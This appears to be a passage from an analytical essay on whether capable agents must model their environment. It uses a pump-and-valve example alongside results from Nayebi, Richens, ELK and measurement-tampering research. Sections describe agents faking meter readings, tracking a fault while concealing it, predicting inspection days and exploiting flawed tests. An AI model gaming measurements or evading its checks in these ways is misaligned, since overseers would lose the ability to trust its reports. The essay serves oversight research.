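These results concern optimal policies for a single decision, although that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not measure how strong an incentive is. Strength is essential for agents that make mistakes, because ignoring a weak incentive may add less regret than they already have.

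### How many mistakes does low regret allow?

Nayebi measures an agent's strength by its bets on what it will observe. Each test consists of a sequence of actions and a possible result, such as running the pump today and finding the tank full this evening. Before the actions begin, the agent bets for or against the result by setting a bit that doesn't affect the environment, and it succeeds if the bet is right.

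Suppose the agent's history makes a full tank 90% likely. The right bet succeeds with probability 0.9 and the wrong one with probability 0.1. If the agent makes the wrong bet with probability $w$, it succeeds with probability 0.9 − 0.8$w$, and its regret is 0.89$w$. In general,

$$\delta = w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m},$$

where $m$, the margin, is the distance between the probability of the result and one half. A wrong bet on a near coin-flip costs almost nothing, so regret says little about what the agent does there.

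Nayebi's Theorem 2 applies this to an average over many histories and tests. Let $\bar\delta$ be the average regret and $q$ the share of cases with a margin of at least $\gamma$. In those cases the average probability of a wrong bet satisfies

$$\bar w \le \frac{\bar\delta}{q\,c(\gamma)}, \qquad c(\gamma) = \frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

For example, suppose the result is at least 90% or at most 10% likely in half of the cases, so $\gamma$ is 0.4 and $c(\gamma)$ is 0.89. An agent with an average regret of 4% then makes the wrong bet in at most 9% of those cases.

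Theorem 5 concerns memory. Suppose the agent hears the trace at dawn and must bet at noon, when its instruments give the same readings whether or not the valve is cracked. If it runs the pump, the chance of a full tank is 0.95 with a sound valve and 0.10 with a cracked one. An agent whose memory is the same on both kinds of morning must bet the same way on both. If it always bets on a full tank, its regret is zero on sound mornings and 1 − 0.10/0.90 = 0.89 on cracked ones, which averages 0.44 if the two kinds of morning have equal weight. Always betting against a full tank gives an average of 0.47, and choosing randomly between the two bets gives an average between these values.

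By the theorem, the average regret over pairs of histories is at least $q_A\,c(\gamma)/2$, where $q_A$ is the share of pairs in which the agent's memory merges two histories that call for opposite bets, each with a margin of at least $\gamma$. This minimum is 0.44 if every pair is like the sound and cracked mornings above, and 0.044 if only a tenth of them are.

The result depends heavily on which tests go into the average. Nayebi requires a fair number of confident cases on each side, because otherwise an agent that always made the same bet could have low regret. Low average regret also guarantees little about topics that seldom come up. If only 5% of the tests concern the valve, then by one of Nayebi's corollaries an agent with 2% average regret could merge histories that call for opposite bets in up to 90% of the valve cases. An agent can therefore do very well overall and know almost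 nothing about the subject its overseers care about.

Another corollary concerns agents that store nothing unnecessary in memory. If two such agents have almost no regret on the same tests, they remember exactly the same distinctions, although they may encode them differently. These are the distinctions that change a confident bet. If the pump and its bypass were the only task, neither agent would distinguish frost from corrosion.

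### Agents that must succeed in every environment

A rare situation has little effect on an average, so an agent can handle it badly and still do well on average. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by requiring the agent to come close to the best possible result in each of several environments, called domains. Nobody tells the agent which domain it is in, so it has to work that out from experience.

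The theorem concerns two domains that share an observable state but require different actions there. It assumes that any nearly optimal policy is likely to reach that state in both domains, that no action there is good in both, and that good actions are clearly more valuable than the rest. Under these conditions, the agent's memory at the shared state must differ between the domains.

The good actions must be disjoint because otherwise the agent may not need memory. If running the pump gently worked almost as well as the best action on both sound and cracked mornings, an agent could do that every day. An agent doesn't need to distinguish two domains in its memory if one action is good enough in both, even if their transition probabilities are very different.

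Let $\varepsilon$ be the most value the agent loses in either domain, $g$ the gap between good and bad actions, and $\rho$ the minimum probability of reaching the shared state. Let $\beta$ be the discount factor, by which each step of delay reduces the value of a reward. If the agent reaches the shared state after $t$ steps in both domains, then

$$\text{difference between memories} \ge 1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{\rho\,\beta^{t} g}.$$

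The difference is a total variation distance, which is 0 when the agent's memory has the same distribution in both domains and 1 when the two distributions don't overlap. Suppose the agent always reaches the state after 10 steps, the discount factor is 0.99, the gap is 0.5 and the loss is 0.05. The difference is then at least 0.78, so if the two domains were equally common, someone who saw only the agent's memory could in principle name the domain correctly at least 89% of the time.

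Yamin and colleagues tested this in a small maze. A corridor forks into an upper and a lower arm, each ending at a possible destination. The up and down controls work normally in one domain and are reversed in the other. The agent knows its destination but not which domain it is in. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the correct destination and loses 0.01 for each step.

The researchers trained six kinds of agent, each in eight runs of 5,000 episodes. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a fact from a network's internal activations, to identify the domain while the agent was at the fork.

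| Agent | Success rate | Accuracy of the probe on return visits to the fork |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 50% |
| Sees its last few steps | 0.88 | 97% |
| Recurrent memory of positions | 0.75 | 97% |
| Recurrent memory of positions and actions | 0.78 | 100% |
| No memory, told the domain | 1.00 | not reported |
| Recurrent memory, told the domain | 0.78 | not reported |

On the first visit to the fork, the probe did no better than chance for any of the four agents that had to infer the domain, because nothing in the corridor shows which way the controls work. Once an agent with memory had entered an arm and come back, the probe could almost always identify the domain from that memory. These agents received reward only for reaching the right place, not for identifying the domain.

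The success rates also reflect how hard the agents were to train. An agent without memory could have succeeded half the time by always pressing the same button at the fork, so lack of memory alone can't explain its score of 0.19. The recurrent agents performed no better when the researchers told them the domain, so their failures probably had a cause other than not knowing the domain.

No agent in this maze can meet the theorem's standard. An agent arriving at the fork for the first time has to guess, so in at least one domain its average loss must be half the loss from a wrong turn or more. The theorem covers only agents that lose less than that. The experiment illustrates the reasoning behind the theorem but doesn't test its exact conditions.

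### Models that are wrong about irrelevant facts

An agent can plan perfectly with a false model if the errors don't affect its plans. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise. To evaluate a policy $\pi$ in state $s$, a planner adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of whatever state comes next:

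$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')\right].$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $p$ the transition probability and $v$ a function that assigns a value to each state. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if this calculation always gives the same answer with both models.

Suppose an intact valve has a 12% chance of cracking from frost by tomorrow and an 8% chance of corroding through. An accurate model gives these chances, while a second model gives 2% and 18%. Both models put the total chance of a break at 20%, so if the agent values both kinds of broken valve equally, the second model is just as useful for delivering water, even though it is badly wrong about frost.

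Adding policies and value functions to the list rules out more models. Grimm and colleagues show that only the true model remains once the list has as many independent policies as there are actions and as many independent value functions as there are states. They also found that ignoring irrelevant facts can help. In simulated navigation, catching and pole-balancing tasks, models built for value equivalence led to better policies than models built to predict every transition, especially when the researchers restricted how much detail a model could hold.

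Giving an agent more goals can force its model to track more facts, but requiring the model to evaluate more policies does not necessarily do so. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that a model give the correct long-run value of each policy under the actual reward. Many different models can meet this requirement even when it covers every possible policy, and an optimal policy for any of them is also optimal in the real environment. If some part of the state never affects the reward, such as the background of an image, the model can be arbitrarily wrong about how it changes. An agent could therefore evaluate every possible way of running the pump and know nothing about how frost works. Frost would matter only if someone gave the agent other goals.

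Even a perfect record on the theorems' diagnostic goals does not settle what would have happened after a different action, a question accident investigators often ask. Nayebi shows this with an example of the following form. Suppose a valve cracked overnight at high pressure, and the overseers ask whether low pressure would have saved it. In one possible environment, a hidden flaw cracks half the valves each night whatever the pressure. In another, half the valves would crack only at high pressure and the other half only at low pressure. In both environments, a valve has a 50% chance of cracking at either pressure, so they have the same transition probabilities and the same best policies for any goal of the kind used in the theorems. Yet low pressure would have saved the valve only in the second.

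### Do the theorems already pay for accuracy?

In Nayebi's tests, the agent sets a "report bit", a statement about the future that has no other effect on the environment. Rewarding success on these tests would mean rewarding accurate reports. But the argument is about agents that get no such reward, like the pump controller, whose status line is not scored. The diagnostic goals of Richens and colleagues raise a similar problem, because the agent's first action matters only as a bet on how often something will happen.

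One could therefore object that the theorems assume what the argument is supposed to establish. An agent rewarded for winning bets about the valve will unsurprisingly track the valve. The argument requires that an agent trained only to deliver water would also win those bets, which has not yet been shown.

Nayebi replies that the report bit is only a convenience, because any agent can commit itself internally to one of two incompatible plans before it acts. The theorems also apply to any agent that does well at the bets, however it acquired the skill. These points answer the objection only where the agent's ordinary tasks contain choices that work like bets.

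The choice between pump and bypass is one. Nayebi's calculation covers any choice between two actions, whose success probabilities we can call $u_1$ and $u_2$. An agent that picks the worse one with probability $w$ has regret

$$\delta = w\,\frac{|u_1 - u_2|}{\max(u_1, u_2)}.$$

This is 0.875$w$ on a morning when the valve is cracked and 0.16$w$ on a morning when it is sound. Nobody scores statements about the valve, but a wrong judgement about it still loses water, so in this case rewarding the outcome also rewards acting on an accurate judgement.

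An ordinary choice usually requires less accuracy than a diagnostic goal. If the trace leaves some doubt about the valve, running the pump is better as long as the chance of a crack is below about 18%. The agent only needs to know whether the chance is above or below that threshold. It can treat a 20% chance and a 90% chance alike, since the bypass is better in both cases. To meet a diagnostic goal, the agent has to make this comparison at many different thresholds.

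A choice also stops being a bet if the agent can try one option and fall back on the other. Richens and colleagues describe the maintenance robot's task as deciding whether to repair the machine or look for an engineer. But the goal of alerting an engineer has no deadline, and in the environments their theorem covers, the robot can always reach one eventually. It could succeed by looking for an engineer every time, without knowing anything about repairs. Its choice depends on the difficulty of the repair only if time is short or it might fail to find an engineer. Similarly, the agents in the maze could learn how the controls worked by taking a step and seeing where they went.

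Ordinary tasks are therefore most like bets when mistakes are serious and hard to reverse, and the agent must choose before the truth becomes obvious. The pump example fits if a flooded pipe can't be drained by evening.

Further tests are needed to show that an agent models how situations work as well as distinguishing between them. Yamin and colleagues prove a second theorem, under which approximate transition probabilities can be decoded from an agent's memory. They add auxiliary goals whose values are predictions about the next state, and assume that the memory contains enough information to estimate those values. Their maze experiment suggests that ordinary goals are sometimes enough, since the agents were not trained on the auxiliary goals. Using the memory of the recurrent agent that saw only positions, a decoder mispredicted the next position at the fork 17% of the time, compared with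 46% for a guess that ignored the memory. However, the only thing hidden from this agent was how the controls worked, and it needed that information to reach its destination.

### More goals and longer horizons

The best reply to the objection is that a general agent has many goals, and the more goals it has, the more facts are relevant to its decisions. When the pump's controller only had to deliver water, the cause of a crack made no difference. Suppose the agent also has to arrange repairs. A patch works on 90% of frost cracks and 20% of corroded valves, while a replacement works 70% of the time on either. If frost causes 60% of the cracks, an agent that knows the cause succeeds with probability 0.82, and one that doesn't can reach only 0.70. Any agent with regret below 14% on this task must therefore distinguish the two causes, provided its signals allow it.

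Longer horizons have a similar effect, because small differences accumulate. Suppose the goal is to get through a period without a crack. Low pressure carries a daily risk of 0.4%, and high pressure carries a daily risk of 0.1% or 1%, depending on the make of the valve.

| Daily risk at high pressure | Better choice | Regret of the wrong choice over 1 day | Regret of the wrong choice over 100 days |
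|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | high pressure | 0.3% | 26% |
| 1% | low pressure | 0.6% | 45% |

An agent that ignores the make of the valve loses less than 1% of its possible success over one day, but can lose almost half over 100 days. For much the same reason, the theorem of Richens and colleagues guarantees more accurate models for agents with longer goals.

This reply makes the second premise more plausible for highly general agents. But it covers a fact only if the agent is competent at the goals that make the fact relevant, and those goals have enough weight in the record of competence that the overseers rely on. Nayebi writes that no theorem about representations can guarantee that an agent distinguishes states "that are never tested by the goals".

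The facts overseers most want to know may have no bearing on the agent's goals. Suppose water leaking from a cracked valve contaminates a neighbour's well. If none of the agent's goals involves the well, the agent can run the pump, order repairs and plan years ahead without tracking the contamination. The designers may have left the well out of the reward only because they didn't know about it, in which case they would have no other warning of the contamination.

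## Does the agent still need the truth when it is paid for what its overseers see?

So far, the pump's controller has been rewarded for water in the tank. Many real rewards depend instead on a sensor, a test or a person's approval. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) mentions developers who check whether a program passes certain tests, not whether it always behaves as intended. It also describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a power plant and, instead of generating electricity, hacks the electricity meters or buys electricity and resells it.

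With a reward like this, an agent has low regret if it is good at getting the right measurement. The theorems then concern whatever determines the measurement, which may no longer include the water if the agent can set the reading itself.

### Paying for a normal reading

Suppose the overseers fit a flow meter to the pipe that fills the tank and reward the agent whenever the meter reads normal in the evening. As before, the valve is cracked on 20% of mornings, and the vibration trace shows which ones. If the agent runs the pump, the meter reads normal with probability 0.95 when the valve is sound and 0.10 when it is cracked. If the agent opens the bypass, the probability is 0.80 either way. The agent now has a third option, which is to spend the day adjusting the meter so that it reads normal whatever the flow. It can choose only one option each day.

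If adjusting the meter works with probability 0.99 in every case, it does better than running the pump, even when the valve is sound. The best policy is then to adjust the meter every morning. An agent that does this has zero regret without needing to use the trace or track the valve, and the tank stays empty.

If adjusting the meter works with probability 0.85, the best policy is to run the pump when the valve is sound and adjust the meter when it is cracked. This policy succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.93. An agent that ignores the valve succeeds with probability at most 0.85, a regret of 8.6%. Any agent with lower regret must track the valve, even if it uses that information to conceal the cracks.

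| Chance that adjusting works | Best action if sound | Best action if cracked | Best success rate | Regret of ignoring the valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | run the pump | open the bypass | 0.92 | 13% |
| 0.85 | run the pump | adjust the meter | 0.93 | 8.6% |
| 0.90 | run the pump | adjust the meter | 0.94 | 4.3% |
| 0.99 | adjust the meter | adjust the meter | 0.99 | 0 |

Low regret requires tracking more strongly than it requires deception here. With adjusting at 0.85, an agent that honestly opens the bypass on cracked mornings still succeeds with probability 0.92, so its regret is only 1.1%.

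Tampering by a good but imperfect agent is also weak evidence about the valve. A perfect agent would adjust the meter only on the mornings when the valve was cracked, and on all of them, so a log of its adjustments would also be a record of the cracks. But an agent with 5% regret could adjust the meter on every morning with a cracked valve and on 58% of the mornings with a sound one, in which case only 30% of its adjustments would coincide with a crack.

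### Selective and uniform deception

An agent has reason to tamper sparingly if tampering is unreliable or uses up resources. If adjusting works 99% of the time but uses up materials worth 0.14 of a day's reward, it is worth 0.85 of a day's reward on average, and the best policy again adjusts only on mornings when there is a crack.

Some tampering also works only in some circumstances. Suppose the agent can't fix the meter at "normal" but can raise its reading by a set amount while the pump runs. On a cracked morning, the increase offsets the water lost through the crack, and the meter reads normal 99% of the time. On a sound morning, the meter reads too high. Tampering carries no penalty, but an agent that did it every day would usually fail. The best policy tampers only on cracked mornings and succeeds with probability 0.96, while an agent that ignores the valve can reach at most 0.80,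 by always opening the bypass.

In general, an agent needs to track the truth in order to deceive when deception has a significant downside for it or must be selective, but not when deception has little downside and works everywhere. For example, an embezzler needs to know the real figures if he has to make the accounts balance, but not if he can burn the accounts without consequences.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) gives a small example of a shortcut displacing a task. Agents learned to solve a simulated maze with the help of a reward signal designed by an automated search, and all 20 training runs succeeded. Only 4 of 20 runs succeeded when the agents could also use a reset action that tampered with the signal. Late in training, these agents used the reset on 7.9% of steps, compared with 14.3% for an agent choosing at random, so counting resets would have been a poor way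 to detect the problem. An agent that stops solving the maze has less reason to track what is in it.

Overseers can make uniform deception harder by adding sensors. If the agent has to adjust three meters, and each adjustment independently works 95% of the time, all three read normal only 86% of the time, so the agent again needs the trace. But if each adjustment works 99% of the time, running the pump through a sound valve becomes the better choice only when there are at least six meters. Even with six, ignoring the valve leads to a regret of only 0.7%. These figures also assume that no single hack reaches all the meters. Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on extra sensors, partly because overseers could have to keep adding them to guard against their own system.

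### Occasional checks

Overseers can achieve more by occasionally measuring the outcome itself. Suppose adjusting the meter works 99% of the time, but on a random share $c$ of days, which the agent can't predict, an inspector looks into the tank and bases the reward on what she finds. Adjusting then earns the reward with probability $0.99(1-c)$, while the value of the other two actions stays the same.

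| Share of days checked | Value of adjusting | Best action if sound | Best action if cracked | Regret of ignoring the valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.97 | adjust the meter | adjust the meter | 0 |
| 10% | 0.89 | run the pump | adjust the meter | 5.0% |
| 15% | 0.84 | run the pump | adjust the meter | 9.4% |
| 25% | 0.74 | run the pump | open the bypass | 13% |

Once the inspector checks more than about 4% of days, the best policy depends on whether the valve is cracked. Until she checks about 19% of days, the best response to a crack is still to adjust the meter. Between these rates, the best policy tracks cracks and conceals them, so a modest number of checks can make the agent need the truth again without making it honest.

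The inspector can measure the water without knowing anything about valves, but the agent needs to track the valve because the water depends on it. She can also check less often if she penalizes tampering. If the penalty is ten days' reward for every adjustment she catches, checking 1% of days lowers the value of adjusting to about 0.88.

But her visits must be hard to predict. If she checks one random day in seven, an agent that ignores the valve has a regret of 8.7%. If she always comes on Mondays, the best policy adjusts the meter on the other six days and needs the trace only on Mondays. Ignoring the valve then gives a regret of 1.7%.

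Friedl and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent answers questions about the weather using reports from one station. The station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". If the developers score answers against those reports, the agent should repeat the reading. If they check answers against another station, a capable agent must instead estimate the real wind from the remaining measurements and typical conditions. Unlike the pump's controller, this agent is rewarded for its statements, but in both cases an independent check makes the real state of the world matter again.

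Human approval can work in the same way. Suppose nine in ten raters of the pump's performance look only at the meter, while the tenth has also spoken to the people who use the water and can judge whether the tank was filled. If the agent can't tell which kind of rater it will get, it is in the same situation as with checks on 10% of days. If it can tell, it can adjust the meter for the uninformed raters and consult the trace only for the informed ones.

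A model of the raters can't always replace a model of the world. An informed rater's verdict depends on what happened, so the agent can't predict it well without tracking what happened. The same is true of an evaluation simulator, an agent that gives the answers its evaluator would judge correct, when its evaluator is informed. If the evaluator sees only the meter, a model of the meter and of the evaluator's reactions may be enough.

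### Why a predictor might need to represent the theft

An agent that acts can bring about favorable readings, but a system trained only to predict readings must predict the unfavorable ones accurately too. This difference matters in the diamond-vault scenario of Christiano and colleagues. The trained predictor in that scenario only forecasts the camera's video for each proposed plan, and the humans who judge the forecasts can't follow most of the plans.

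In the pump example, prediction can require more information than control. After the action "run the pump", the probability of a normal reading is 0.95 or 0.10, depending on the valve. A predictor that ignored the trace would have to give 0.78 every time, and its mean squared error would be 0.172 instead of 0.056. An accurate predictor therefore needs to track the crack even if the best plan is to adjust the meter every day. This holds only if its training data include days when the pump ran. If all the data come from a controller that always adjusts the meter, the right prediction is always 0.99 and the trace is useless again.

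Christiano and his co-authors expect a capable predictor to represent tampering for this kind of reason. They consider a predictor that works out the probabilities of many connected facts and uses them to predict the video. If it predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering must appear somewhere in those probabilities. In a talk, Christiano gave the simpler example of a video model that infers the positions and velocities of objects because this helps it predict the next frame.

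Hidden events can also have visible consequences later. In one variant of the scenario, the robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. A predictor that represented only the picture on the screen would not predict the rip. There may also be signs beforehand. *some hacky elk ideas*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that readings after successful tampering can be identical to normal ones, but that earlier readings, which the humans can't interpret, led the predictor to expect the tampering.

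These arguments apply only to facts that affect the readings. Christiano and colleagues describe another robber who tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and later steals the diamond without leaving a trace. They use this case to show how a system trained to answer questions quickly could go wrong, because once the camera is compromised, humans' beliefs are settled before the diamond's fate is. A predictor must represent the tampering to get the video right, but after that it can predict the video without working out whether the theft takes place.

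That much might satisfy the overseers, because they could reject any plan under which the camera stops showing what is in the room. They would not necessarily learn where the diamond was. Similarly, a predictor of the pump's meter may need to represent that someone has adjusted the meter, but after the adjustment, the reading no longer depends on whether water is flowing.

A predictor may also fail to learn things that would help it predict. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the 2021 report, later proposed a toy version of the vault in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. A robot moves around a grid containing rocks and a diamond. Two cameras record the colour of whatever is in front of them, and a pressure plate measures the weight on it. A model has to predict these readings from the starting position and the robot's actions. ARC expected that the model would probably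 need extra prediction targets, such as the actual state of the grid, to learn how the environment works. Training on the sensor readings alone might therefore leave it without the knowledge overseers want to extract.

### A benchmark for measurement tampering

ARC's proposed remedy was to find out why a model predicts a picture of a diamond in ordinary cases, and then check whether the same reason applies in a new case. Roger and colleagues tested simpler techniques for a related problem they call measurement tampering, in which an AI system manipulates several measurements at once so that an outcome appears to have occurred when it hasn't.

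They built four collections of text examples, each with several measurements and a true answer:

| Examples | Measurements | True answer |
|---|---|---|
| Python programs in which a robber and a protector act on a vault | the contents' shine, hardness and printed description | is the diamond still there? |
| Stories about an AI system with a profit target | what an auditor would find in three inquiries | did it make the profit? |
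| Texts revised according to a list of conditions | whether the result has three properties | did the final condition hold? |
| Short computer programs with test cases | whether each test passes | is the program correct? |

Some examples in each collection were "trusted", meaning that their measurements always matched the truth. The rest included fake positives, in which every measurement was favourable but the outcome had not occurred. The vault collection had 5,000 trusted training examples and 20,000 others, of which 10% were fake positives and 40% were real positives.

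The researchers trained language models to predict the measurements, then tried to turn these predictors into detectors of fake positives without giving them the true answers for the untrusted examples. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing would score 0.5.

Unsuccessful tampering often leaves measurements that disagree, so the researchers trained a probe to distinguish such cases from trusted ones, hoping it would also respond to successful tampering. It scored 0.93 on the vault programs. Another probe, trained to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, scored 0.91. But on the program-correctness examples, no technique did better than the simplest baselines.

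The vault results show that a model trained to predict measurements can carry information about whether those measurements are genuine, but not that it inferred what happened to the diamond. When the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters, both prediction and detection worked almost as well as before. They took this as a hint that the models relied mostly on patterns unrelated to knowledge of Python's syntax. They also used the true answers to choose which techniques to feature, which may make the results look somewhat better.

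Roger and colleagues had hoped that predicting the measurements would require computing the true answer first, but they acknowledge that no simple test can confirm this. They describe how, in the program-correctness examples, a model could predict whether a test passes by checking for errors only in the lines that the test uses, without determining whether the whole program is correct. As with the pump's meter, modeling the measurement may be enough.

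The main results come from models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and none of the models in the study tampered with the measurements. Roger and colleagues wrote the discrepancies into fixed examples, so their results concern predictors, not agents that had learned to deceive. A commenter on the LessWrong page *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* doubted that anyone could construct robust and redundant measurements for most important tasks. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston and colleagues (2025) later found detectors that worked well on some tasks, but none that worked across all their models and tasks.

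### Models that learned to pass flawed tests

More recent experiments have trained the model that deceives. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models to write programs and rewarded them for the share of tests passed. The tests were incomplete and had known loopholes. A complete set of tests, which did not affect the reward, measured whether the programs were correct.

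The pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%. The pass rate on the complete tests reached 49% about 100 steps into training, then fell to 12%. By the end, almost 65% of the programs passed the flawed tests but failed the real task.

At successive stages of training, Beigi and colleagues showed the model a program without its test results and asked whether the program solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and what would explain any difference. Other language models scored the answers. The scores for judging correctness rose first, followed by those for predicting the test results and then those for reasoning about loopholes. All three rose before the model began exploiting the tests regularly. When the researchers rewarded real correctness instead, exploitation fell but the scores stayed high. Exploitation quickly returned when the researchers brought back the flawed tests.

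This is consistent with an agent tracking a fact that it also conceals, but it doesn't show that the flawed reward made the tracking necessary. The models had already learned about programming before this training began, and the scores depend on the models' answers to questions, so part of the rise may be because the models became more likely to discuss loopholes.

The order of events suggests another explanation. For roughly the first 100 steps, correct programs were becoming more common, so writing and recognizing them was probably a good way to earn reward. If a loophole later worked on every problem, the model could earn reward without judging correctness, just as the pump's controller can ignore the valve once adjusting the meter always works. The reward would then favor neither keeping nor losing that ability, unless it interfered with earning reward.

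## Is a model contained in a policy something the agent knows?

Suppose the agent's goals do make the crack matter. It opens the bypass on mornings when the valve is cracked and runs the pump on other mornings, while its status line reads "sound" every day. According to the third premise, this agent knows about the crack. ELK researchers tend to assume something similar. Friedl and colleagues list, as one of the problem's assumptions, that the AI system "in some sense" knows and believes things about its environment. The theorems seem to provide a way to replace that assumption with a proof.

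### What the theorem's authors claim

Richens and colleagues write that a sufficiently general agent "must have learned" a model of its environment, and that learning its policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning the model. They acknowledge proving only that the policy encodes the model. They have not shown that the agent uses it for planning or anything else, and they disclaim any deeper conclusion about what the agent knows.

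These statements are consistent, because encoding concerns what someone could calculate from the policy. A printed tide table contains enough information to work out how long the moon takes to orbit the Earth, but we wouldn't say that the table knows this.

The theorem recovers the environment's true probabilities, which may not be the probabilities the agent uses, if it uses any. Suppose an agent expects a sound valve to crack on 10% of high-pressure days, when the true figure is 30%. In the engineer's bets on 25 trials, it switches to "at most $k$ cracks" at $k = 2$, where it expects to win 54% of the time. At the true crack rate, it wins only 0.9% of the time. Its regret on that bet is 0.99, so the theorem does not cover this agent.

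This agent falls under the variant for misinformed agents instead, which requires success only by the standard of the agent's own, subjective model $M$:

$$P_M(\text{success} \mid \pi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P_M(\text{success} \mid \pi').$$

The engineer's estimate would then be 2/25, or 0.08, which is close to the 10% the agent expects and far from the true value. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model and acts consistently with it, so the result can't be evidence that it has one. The original theorem doesn't assume this, so it doesn't show whether the agent has a subjective model at all.

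An agent can also know more than is evident from its policy. Richens and colleagues point out that it might have an accurate model but plan badly with it, and its regret could then be too high for the theorem to apply. Someone who examined its internal activations might still find that knowledge.

### A lookup table with the same policy

Suppose the vibration sensor can produce 1,000 distinguishable traces, 200 of them from cracked valves, and the agent may face any of 40 goals. One controller is a network that first classifies the trace as "sound" or "cracked" and then picks an action to suit the goal. Another is a lookup table with 40,000 entries, one action for each pairing of trace and goal. An engineer filled in the table by copying the network's choices, so the two controllers always act the same way.

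The theorems of Richens and colleagues start from the policy, so anything they prove about the network also holds for the table. If the network knows about the crack and the table doesn't, the difference must lie in something the theorems don't cover. Whether there is such a difference depends on which of several accounts of knowledge is correct.

### Knowledge as information

*Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) uses a definition of knowledge that computer scientists often apply to machines. An agent knows a fact if it is true in every world that is possible given the agent's information. For a machine, these are the worlds compatible with its internal state. After the network receives one of the 200 cracked traces, it is in a state that occurs only when the valve is cracked, so by this definition it knows that the valve is cracked. The lookup table also knows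 this once the trace has picked out an entry.

The overseers' hard drive has the same trace on it, so by this definition it knows about the crack too, and so do the overseers if we count their files as part of them. But the oversight problem arose because the overseers have the trace and still don't know, in the ordinary sense, what is wrong with the valve. The definition suits a designer working out which parts of a system have enough information to act correctly. It doesn't require that a part be able to answer questions about what it knows.

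Whether the controller counts as knowing the chance of a crack also depends on which worlds the analyst considers. If the chance is 30% in all of them, everything in the pumping station counts as knowing it, including the valve. To learn anything specific about the controller, the analyst has to include worlds where the chance is different and ask whether training there would have left the controller in a different state.

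A looser version measures how much information one thing carries about another, without requiring certainty. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, part of a sequence of forum posts called *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) explains why this is not enough either. He describes a go-kart that drives straight until it hits a wall, corrects its course a little and continues, all while saving everything its sensors detect to a hard drive. The drive carries more information about the track than the memory of a second go-kart that models the bends and steers round them, but the second go-kart is the one we would say knows the track. In another example from the sequence, a computer locates an object with a camera. Light from the object also strikes the computer's case and alters it very slightly, so in principle the case carries information about the object's position too.

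Much of what we mean by coming to know something is working things out from information we already have, such as the shape of a bend from a recording. This adds no information to the recording and usually discards a good deal. The pump's overseers, like the go-kart's hard drive, have the information but have not worked out what it implies.

### Knowledge as what guides action

Flint then tries to define knowledge in terms of action. This involves moving an agent without warning into a different environment and comparing its performance with what it would have achieved if it had been there from the start. The larger the shortfall, the more the agent had committed to a view of its old environment and, by this definition, the more it knew about that environment.

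For the pump, this would mean secretly swapping the valve after the controller has received the trace. With the success rates used earlier, a controller that received a "sound" trace but now has a cracked valve runs the pump and succeeds with probability 0.10, when opening the bypass would have given it 0.80. After the opposite swap, it gets 0.80 instead of 0.95. A controller that opens the bypass every day loses nothing from either swap. The test separates controllers that respond to the valve from those that don't. The data-recording go-kart fails, as it should, and the lookup table passes just as the network does.

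Flint rejects this definition too. He imagines a ship that sinks after its crew has drawn an accurate map of a coastline but before anyone can use it. No action depended on the map, but anyone who had boarded the ship would have said that it contained knowledge. Charlie Steiner suggests in a comment on the post that we say this because we expect whoever finds a map to be able to read it. The example matters for oversight because the agent may never act on the facts that overseers want to ask about, such as the cause of a crack.

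Decision theorists have a more exact account of belief as a guide to action. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes a tradition, going back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, of inferring what people believe from what they choose. If someone is offered a choice between a dollar if one event happens and a dollar if another does, her choice shows which event she thinks is more likely. On the simplest version of this view, to have a belief is just to be disposed to act and bet in this way.

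One choice reveals little. When the pump's controller opens a bypass that works 80% of the time, it acts as if the chance of a crack is above 18%. An engineer could learn more by making the bypass worse:

| Chance that the bypass works | Opening it makes sense if the chance of a crack is above |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 18% |
| 0.50 | 53% |
| 0.20 | 88% |

A controller that still opened the bypass in the last case would be acting as if it were nearly certain of the crack. The diagnostic goals in the theorems are bets like this one, with the odds varied in the same way, so the theorems come closest to establishing belief on this account. They come just as close for the lookup table, since it makes every bet that the network makes. Someone who thinks of belief as a disposition will accept that result, while a critic will treat it as a reason to think of belief differently.

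A further question is what the belief is about. According to success semantics, a view that philosophers developed from a remark of Ramsey's, a belief is about whatever condition would make the actions based on it succeed. Opening the bypass is the right action when the valve is cracked, but also when silt has blocked it. If the controller does the same thing in both cases, its behaviour supports at most a belief that water won't get through the valve. Also having to choose between replacing the valve and flushing the pipe would separate the two conditions, as the repair task earlier separated frost from corrosion.

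### Belief as an observer's interpretation

In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, an observer makes sense of a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) expresses this idea mathematically and uses it to repair the old claim that every good regulator has a model.

Their observer may attribute beliefs to a machine only if those beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would. The reasoner starts with a set of conditions the environment might be in. After each action and sensor reading, she works out which conditions could come next and removes any that the reading rules out. She may forget things, so her new set can be larger than necessary, but she can't remove a condition without a reason.

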